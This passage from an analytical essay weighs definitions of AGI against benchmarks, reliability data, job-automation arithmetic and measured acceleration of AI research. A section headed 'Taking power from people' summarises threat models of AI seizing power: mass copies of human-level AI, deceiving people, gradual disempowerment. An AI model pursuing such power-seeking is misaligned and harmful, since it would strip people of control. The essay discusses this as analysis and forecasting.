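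But the index is poor evidence about everyday skills, because most adults can't design a building or animate a film and would probably score much lower than 41.3%. The index shows that models fail at many jobs that specialists can do, which matters for Legg's full AGI but much less for his minimal AGI.

Epoch's tests are closer to ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff gave AI models tasks they regularly do themselves, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of a colleague. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October, averaging 65% of the points. Because tasks can earn partial credit, this is not the share of tasks they finished, and a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still leave a colleague with a lot of work.

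A month later, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. Epoch's staff are skilled researchers, so this standard is also well above that of the average adult. But unlike the freelance projects, the tasks all come from one workplace, where a typical employee has to do several of them.

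AI performance on expert work is uneven too. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall but bad at software engineering. Even skills that look similar, such as programming and mathematics, don't always improve together.

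### Reliability

An average score doesn't show whether a system is reliable. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") reports that GPT-6 can work alone for 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

The model's mistakes are probably concentrated in certain tasks, since it can do some very long tasks and fails some short ones. If it made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, its 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks would imply a 50% success rate on tasks of about 3.6 hours, but its success rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take 12 hours. Xinzhiyuan reports something similar from the Remote Labor Index, where the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it.

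This inconsistency makes the model harder to use than a person with the same average performance. A manager soon learns which jobs to give a slow but steady assistant, but will find it harder to plan around one who finishes a 12-hour task on Monday and fails a one-hour task on Tuesday for no obvious reason.

### Running a shop and learning on the job

Running a small business takes many ordinary skills. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved requests for time off without enough thought and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop is weak evidence, and many human owners lose money at first, but the AI failed to pay the rent on time, which is not a hard problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

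Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave a longer list of weaknesses in spring 2026. He thought AI was still worse than almost all people at projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also thought it was bad at dealing with people who were trying to cheat it, knowing how confident to be, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Astra came out months later, so some of his examples may be out of date. He listed simple web navigation, for instance, but OpenAI now presents filling in forms and updating customer records as strengths.

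AI systems have probably become better at asking clarifying questions. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who is changing careers wants a website for job applications. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into. Any competent assistant would ask this, but mathematics benchmarks don't measure whether a system does.

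Learning on the job has improved less clearly. In Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, Astra can now keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work, which helps within that project. But Huxiu points out that the shorthand Astra invents for one game disappears afterwards, so its skill doesn't build up from task to task. A human employee is usually faster in the second month than in the first. An evaluator could test a model for similar improvement by giving it the same job for several weeks and plotting its errors, which is close to what Ng's proposed work experience would do.

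AI systems are also weak at physical household tasks. Todd mentions that AI can't make a sandwich, and none of the scores in OpenAI's announcement involves a robot. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that still falls short of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. This weakness counts against these systems only if general intelligence includes physical skills. Most definitions that AI companies use exclude such skills, but an ordinary list of everyday skills would probably begin with them.

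### The weekend trip to Boston

In early 2025, the AI researcher Jack Morris remarked that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. Newman (2025) opened *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* with this remark and asked why it rang true. The essay annoyed a mathematician who insisted that proving the hypothesis would take judgment and creativity.

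Newman's example was planning a child's summer activities, a harder version of the trip. The planner has to find out what the child likes, ask the other parents about their schedules, chase the ones who don't reply, and satisfy hundreds of constraints such as opening times and age limits. Although no single step is difficult, it is hard to keep track of everything for weeks while other people change their minds.

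Newman discussed such examples with a group that included AI researchers, an economist and a startup founder. They broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome. He also warned that FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though very hard for people, didn't measure these vaguer skills. Since then, Astra has nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but memory is still a problem.

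The first half of Morris's remark came true in November 2026, though a mathematician guided the proof. The second half depends on the word "reliably". A model that can search the web and operate a booking site could probably plan a decent weekend in Boston much of the time. But none of the benchmarks in the table measures how often such a plan would work, and an 80% success rate would be too low if failure left the traveler without a hotel room.

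### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He guessed that people might look back on Astra as the model that started it. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed that Astra can operate a computer, for example to work through spreadsheets and fill in forms. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so neither man was a neutral observer.

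Brockman emphasized spreadsheets, so he was appealing to breadth at least as much as to hard problems. But the announcement contained little evidence that Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the announcement left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work.

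OpenAI's leaders didn't agree with each other either. Huxiu reports that within about ten days of Brockman's statement, Sam Altman said the company hadn't quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and chief research officer Mark Chen put progress at 80%. People who define AGI differently would still disagree whatever the system could do, so their disagreement doesn't establish Huxiu's conclusion that AGI hasn't arrived.

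Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was very confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to test the claim against.

The AGI Society, which is associated with an academic conference and journal on AGI, made the most systematic comparison. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. These include Alan Turing's imitation game (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), the coffee test, the student test, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage.

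Evidence is missing for much of the comparison. The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Astra had strong results in reasoning, computer use, programming and science, but nobody had directly tested it on several other proposed components of general intelligence. It may have those skills, so the comparison doesn't refute Brockman, but it does show how much he was asking people to assume.

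The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. An internal model more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra helped formalize and check it. Crediting "AI" with the proof, the spreadsheets and the games treats several systems as one, but the breadth standard is about what a single system can do or learn.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI at work, called Fable 5.2 almost AGI, or "jagged AGI". A jagged system is superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. The phrase describes the scores well but doesn't explain why they are uneven.

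### Why abilities are jagged

Newman's explanation, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about tasks with a definite test, is that AI improves fastest where developers can easily measure success. On this view, the gaps come more from training than from anything fundamental about machine intelligence, and they should shrink as developers find ways to measure ordinary work. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index and AutomationBench fits this view well.

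Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the unevenness to last. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they reject a single scale that runs from narrow AI through the human level to superintelligence, because nobody has a neutral way to weight all the possible goals and environments. People have a "familiar" pattern of strengths and weaknesses. AI has a different structure and history, so its intelligence will be "strange," combining brilliant insights with errors that hardly any person would make.

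Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody concludes that people lack intelligence because they fall for optical illusions, even though this might look just as ridiculous to a creature that doesn't.

Walsh could well be right that an eight-year-old can beat Astra at something, but neither one such failure nor one spectacular success would show whether Astra has general intelligence. An IQ score may be a fair sign of a person's wider abilities because those abilities are correlated in humans, but that needn't be true of machines.

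They are clearly right about single results, such as the Riemann proof. Their argument is less helpful once the failures add up, because by their own definition a system that fails at a large share of ordinary goals is less general, however strange its mind is. They also rely on abilities being only weakly correlated, but the studies of language models found strong correlations. It's also not obvious that particular gaps will last, since the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 99.9% between two OpenAI models two months apart.

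Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with the first language models suggests an explanation for the breadth of their skills rather than the gaps. People write about nearly everything they do, so a program that learns to continue any text has to learn something about recipes, contracts, geometry and grief. A chess program isn't exposed to any of these subjects, however well it plays.

This explains why Claude is so much broader than Deep Blue. It also predicts weak spots where people write little down, such as how hard to grip an egg or who really decides about holidays in a particular office. But it doesn't explain why AI has improved so much more in mathematics than in other subjects people have written a lot about. Explaining that seems to require Newman's point about measurable success.

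Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, questions whether human abilities are as unified as people assume. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who distinguish having many capabilities from being intelligent. For them, intelligence means doing "more with less", by finding a few general ideas and applying them widely. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electric forces and sound with the same simple formula. They think language models are more like a huge collection of separate calculators.

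Kilov replies that people, too, can fail to apply what they have learned to a new problem. In a 1980 experiment, participants had to find a way to destroy a stomach tumor with rays without harming the surrounding healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who used the same idea, capturing a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 participants solved the problem when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another version, everyone solved it after a hint to use the story.

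Experts do no better outside their specialty:

- Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart patients.
- Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no faster than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture book.
- Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces stand at random.
- Experienced accountants had more trouble than beginners in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

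Kilov calls this pattern an archipelago, with islands of skill and few bridges between them. He argues that if people count as intelligent despite it, an AI made of millions of specialized modules should count as a general intelligence too.

Kilov extends the argument to great discoveries, which he thinks may owe more to many attempts and good selection than to a special gift for general principles. If 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, some will get at least 15 heads by luck alone and look as if they had a technique. Kilov puts the number at about ten, but it is about 207, which strengthens his point. If he is right, a discovery is weak evidence of broad ability even in a person.

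Kilov gives evidence that expertise transfers badly in people, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer well in machines. A theorem-prover won't necessarily be good at law just because both need "reasoning". The evidence also weakens the argument that Astra can't be intelligent because its skills are uneven.

But the archipelago leaves out the wide base of ordinary skills that his experts share, and their ability to learn new specialties. The neurologist who misdiagnoses the heart patient can still drive home, cook dinner and comfort a child, and could have become a cardiologist with a few more years of training. A collection of modules would match these experts only if it already had a module for every task or could learn the missing skills on the job.

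## Which standard better predicts what AI will do to the world?

A firm that wants to hand over its office work to AI needs to know whether the work will get done, not whether Kilov's collection of modules counts as a general intelligence. People could likewise choose between the two standards on practical grounds, using whichever better predicts what AI will do to jobs, science and human safety.

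### Replacing workers

A job consists of many tasks, so an AI that does most of them well may still not replace the person doing it. Suppose an office administrator's 40-hour week divides evenly into ten tasks, such as paying invoices, booking travel and calming angry customers. If an AI does nine of them perfectly but can't do the tenth, four hours of human work remain. If the administrator can do that work for one office after another, one person can cover ten offices, and nine out of ten administrators lose their jobs. But if the tenth task is letting in visitors, who turn up at any hour, every office still needs somebody there all week and nobody loses a job.

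A person may also have to check the nine tasks for mistakes. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing them, that adds nine hours of work a week.

| What the AI can do | Human hours left per office | Offices one person can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a famous conjecture, but none of the ten tasks | 40 | 1 |
| Nine tasks, but the tenth needs someone present all week | 40 | 1 |
| Nine tasks, with checking | 13 | 3 |
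| Nine tasks, without checking | 4 | 10 |
| All ten tasks, without checking | 0 | No one needed |

Small error rates add up too. If an AI gets each task right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get ten tasks in a row right only 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 80%, GPT-6's success rate on tasks of about 70 minutes, that drops to 11%. To get all ten right 99% of the time, an AI would need a 99.9% success rate on each task.

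In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI reduced the radiologists' work without replacing them. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is a success rate for single projects, but a freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and deal with complaints.

A narrow system can eliminate a narrow occupation, as a driverless taxi could replace taxi drivers without being able to learn bookkeeping. Breadth matters more for the workforce as a whole. Workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to jobs those machines couldn't do, but a system that learns new jobs as easily as people do could take those as well. This makes the ability to learn jobs a better warning of mass unemployment than the number of jobs a system can do today. Mass unemployment still might not follow, because cheaper office work may lead firms to order more of it, and some customers will pay extra for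 a human.

### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require generality, so a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities.

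One of Karnofsky's examples of what would qualify is AI that could do most full-time jobs at roughly the cost of employing people, which clearly takes breadth. Another is AI that does everything human scientists do in developing a technology that changes the world. He also included surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could be quite narrow.

If we define AI by its effects, nobody can be sure a system qualifies until those effects arrive. Calling a new model transformative before then is a forecast, and the forecaster still needs to base it on some measurable ability of the model.

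### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could do everything without any single system being general. Developers build AI to provide particular services, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, then stops. Developing a new service involves tasks such as collecting data, training and testing, which other services can automate. When somebody needs a skill that no existing service has, the existing services can together develop a new one that has it.

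Each of Drexler's services fails the breadth standard on its own, but together they could have any effect on the economy that a general agent could. Forecasts should therefore consider the breadth of all available AI, although people usually apply the standard to a single system.

Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect AI agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper than one whose AI only gives advice, because it doesn't have to wait for a person to act on that advice. An agent can also choose what to look up or try next, which helps it find better answers.

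Understanding AI's 2023 article on chess also predicted that specialists would win, but for a different reason. Computing power works equally well for any task, but knowing a lot about French literature won't help an AI design a rocket. Rocket companies keep much of what they know to themselves, so the best AI for rockets should come from them or their partners. This forecast has held up only in part. Claude and GPT-6 Astra each write software, solve research-level mathematics and do freelance work, so a single model now covers far more fields than the article led readers to expect. But private data still matters in some fields, which is why MSD's research data is valuable to Isomorphic Labs.

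Scientists currently use both general and specialized AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Scientists use language models for coding, general analysis and preparing papers, and specialized models for predictions, classification and generating data in their own field. They estimate that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time into more research.

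They also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of demand for checking AI's output. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory. Understanding AI uses the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. A smarter Edison might have tried fewer, but he would still have had to test them.

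Superhuman skill at hard problems predicts progress in mathematics very well, because progress there consists of solving problems. In laboratory science, it mainly predicts the supply of ideas, which is not always what researchers lack. Cancer researchers, for example, already have more candidate drugs than they can test.

### Powerful tools without autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, bases a policy proposal on the case for tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and warns against combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, because a system with only one or two of these is much easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely capable in its field but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

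Aguirre thinks such tools could supply most of what people want from AI, including medical advances. He would cap the computing power developers may use and apply the strictest liability to systems that combine all three properties.

The proposal's weak point is that autonomy is easy to add. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent once someone writes a harness that lets it repeatedly take actions and respond to the results. A very capable general model is therefore always close to having all three properties, and the leading models of late 2026 already work for hours by themselves. The proposal is more convincing for narrow tools, because no harness would enable AlphaFold to run a company.

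### Harm from a single skill

Narrow tools can be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues describe a model that their company used to design drugs. As an experiment, they set it to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them as it normally did. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the molecules, but the model needed no skill beyond designing them to produce the list.

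A more recent case is HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which show that a message came from its supposed sender. HAWK's signatures were meant to be impossible to forge even with a quantum computer, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

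Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides it by about 18 billion billion.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and may have prevented some. A criminal who found a similar flaw in a system that banks already use could forge signatures until somebody noticed, and flaws in ordinary software carry the same kind of risk. Claude is a broad model, so the HAWK result doesn't prove that a pure codebreaking program could have found the attack. But an attacker would have no use for Claude's other skills. The hard-problem standard gives better warning of this kind of danger, because a system meets that standard by finding what experts missed for two years.

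### Taking power from people

Arguments that AI could take power from humanity usually depend on the AI having a broad range of skills. A system trying to take power would have to get money and computers, persuade or deceive people, anticipate what governments will do, and keep the power stations running afterwards. People would resist and look for whatever the system was bad at.

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need superhuman abilities to threaten humanity. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. A coordinated workforce of that size could be a threat even if no copy ever discovered anything. By this argument, a system that can learn a hundred ordinary jobs is more dangerous than one that settles a conjecture.

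Understanding AI replies that much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organizations. Defense contractors, for example, are unlikely to share what they know about weapons with a rogue AI. Building anything new also takes trial and error, usually with a lot of human help, and people won't want to help without knowing what they are doing and why. In an interview for the article, Nick Bostrom answered part of this by saying that a smarter system could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. That seems plausible for building a machine, but less so for a plan that depends on how people react.

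*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that a single system takes over. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI filled those roles, people could lose their influence without any AI planning it. AI as a whole would need broad skills for this to happen, but a collection of systems like Drexler's would be enough.

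Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a system that starts with less breadth could acquire other skills by being good enough at improving AI.

### One narrow skill that could produce the rest

AI research is one occupation among thousands, and a system could in principle excel at it without being able to book a train ticket. But AI research produces better AI, and *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that, according to some economic models, automating this work could compress many years of progress into months.

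Both standards tend to overlook skill at AI research. A broad test would count it as one job on a long list, and a test of hard problems would tend to leave it out because it isn't a famous unsolved problem like the Riemann hypothesis. So researchers have started to measure it separately.

The most detailed attempt so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

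METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

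METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Unreleased models matter a lot to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise a steady pace. He also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

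Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The benchmarks are also close to saturation. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. He still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

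### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to supply 1.5 of the new total of 2 instead of 0.5 of the old total of 1, so they must improve three times as fast.
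2. Better methods take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, tripling the result takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra's range for this step is about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's very uncertain estimate. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If that figure is 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give 1.8 and about 3.2.

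The lesson of the ten-task job applies to these researchers too. A researcher might spend half the week coding and half on other work that AI can't speed up. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work. That would double the amount of other work done, which would require at most twice as much code. Kwa, who has also written for METR about Anthropic's figures, makes this point about strict bottlenecks. Anthropic has reported about eight times as much code, so either AI is speeding up the other work as well or much of the new code has little value.

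### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organizational investment.

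The two assessments agree more about how researchers work than about the pace. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes its coding agents as speeding up research while remaining uneven. The 88% figure doesn't contradict METR, because a person can steer nearly every change and still get much more done in a day.

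The steady index suggests a real difference between the companies, unless the two indexes measure different things. Google DeepMind assessed itself, whereas METR was an outside group that took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Either AI's contribution grew within weeks or the October report understated it.

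### Testing research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of the skill directly. It gave AI models eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill wouldn't affect the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

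If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match work that took an expert 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models are reaching the experts' results much sooner, but their lead over those results is growing more slowly.

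Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% substantially changed one. Forty hours of computing may be too little to invent something new.

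The models had clearer weaknesses in judgment. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden. But the drop is consistent with AI doing best where it gets clear feedback.

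TasteVal also gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose one worth solving. Alpöge made that choice for the Riemann proof. But if the TasteVal trend continues and carries over to leading companies, adding it to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

That forecast holds only if progress spreads to other skills. An automated researcher can most easily improve what it can measure, so it might produce successors that are better at mathematics and programming but only slightly better at handling clients. METR calls the link between its benchmark results and wider real-world ability uncertain. Automated AI research could produce every other skill, but most of the evidence so far is about skills that are easy to test.

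### What to forecast from

Breadth better predicts whether AI will replace workers, provided it includes reliability and the ability to learn. It also better predicts whether AI could take power, though that breadth may be spread across many systems. Superhuman skill in one field better predicts progress in mathematics and harm from codebreaking or toxic chemistry.

Neither standard predicts how soon laboratories will test new ideas or how companies will use their models. Neither seems likely to have predicted the difference between Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reported progress either, since both companies have models that solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 as well as very hard technical problems.

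For AI research, it makes more sense to watch the pace of progress, as Anthropic's safety policy does. Cotra explains that one of the policy's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. This threshold doesn't depend on the models' breadth or the theorems they have proved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended filing to sell shares that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

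## What should the word AGI mean?

Anthropic can apply that threshold without deciding whether one of its models is an AGI. But most arguments about AI use the term, and people often mean different things by it. No experiment can show which meaning is correct, because people decide what words mean. There are still reasons to prefer some meanings over others, because some are more useful or less likely to mislead.

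### Reasons to use the word for breadth

"General" means broad, and the people who spread the term AGI wanted to contrast it with narrow systems such as Deep Blue. Nobody has to keep the original meaning, but newcomers can guess a term's meaning more easily when its words suggest it, and nearly everyone is new to this term. Todd reports that only about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, and about 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for.

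The word "superintelligence" already refers to machines that outdo the best people. If AGI meant the same thing, we would have no word for a machine that can learn a hundred ordinary jobs.

A very demanding definition can hide progress too. If the first named milestone is a machine that matches Einstein, a chess program and a model that writes software and learns new games are both just "not AGI". The LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* proposes the lower levels of baby AGI and weak AGI partly for this reason. It warns that people may keep denying that AGI has arrived until it is too late to do anything about it.

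### Reasons to reserve it for exceptional ability

Todd has the opposite worry. If people hear that AGI is here and their lives go on as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and ignore warnings about stronger systems. He would keep the word for AI that is more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. He argues that AI with a narrower range than people is a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything could work independently, which would be like adding workers to the labor force.

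One writer fears that a high bar for AGI will make people complacent, and the other fears that a low bar will. Neither offers evidence for their prediction about readers. A survey could test this by giving everyone the same description of what current systems can do, telling some people that AGI has arrived and others that it hasn't, and asking how worried they are.

The LessWrong post's author and a commenter disagreed about whether older warnings were about AGI or superintelligence. The author pointed out that even in the *AI 2027* scenario the danger comes from superintelligence, and asked for examples of credible people who had warned of extinction from AGI itself. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of human-level AI copies comes close to an example, since no copy has to be superhuman.

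Writers could use one word for both breadth and power because they expected the two to arrive together. Another commenter recalls that people expected a system with GPT's range to be able to do everything else a person can do on a computer, and didn't foresee one that analyzes differential equations better than most mathematics graduates but can't cite a reference correctly. Now that a system can have breadth or power without the other, we can't use the older writing to decide which of them should keep the name AGI.

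The risk literature gives a reason to define AGI by its effects, as AI that can transform the world. This differs from the hard-problem standard, because an AI could make a great discovery without having that effect. The Riemann proof was an exceptional achievement, but it didn't change how most people work.

"AGI" is better used to mean breadth, as long as the speaker also gives a level of performance. Calling a system "Emerging AGI", as Morris and colleagues did, is much less likely to mislead readers of older warnings about AGI than just calling it "AGI".

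### Reasons to drop it

Milan, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks "AGI" is too vague to be useful, because AI is already superhuman at many things and far below people at many others. He also notices that people now routinely say this and then discuss when AGI will arrive.

His correspondent Andrew Conner compares AGI to an "artificial general machine" that someone in the 19th century might have imagined. Machines are far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. A dishwasher cleans about as well as a person but saves time, and people still do most of the work of making clothes. Nobody can say when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks, and Conner thinks the question is meaningless.

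The analogy explains well why AGI may never have a single arrival date. But Conner accepts that "AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks" would be a meaningful, though fuzzy, statement, and it is very close to some definitions of AGI. A vague word can also have clear cases. When the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model an AGI in 2025, a commenter under Milan's post replied that one might as well say the same of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a 19th-century design for a mechanical computer. Cowen and the commenter disagree about o3, but presumably both would agree that the Analytical Engine is not an AGI.

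Todd would prefer more precise terms. Several of the terms in the table below come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggested "human-level AI", and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "drop-in remote worker".

| Term | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Whether AI can replace all the software engineers at a leading AI project |
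| Superhuman AI Researcher | Whether AI can do all of AI research and development |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Whether AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Whether AI at least equals the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project defines it | Whether AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
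| Drop-in remote worker | Whether a company could hire AI for almost any remote job |
| "A country of geniuses in a datacentre" (Dario Amodei) | The combined ability of a very large number of expert AI systems |
| Human-level AI | How AI compares with people, with no pretense of an exact threshold |
| Transformative AI | How much AI changes society |
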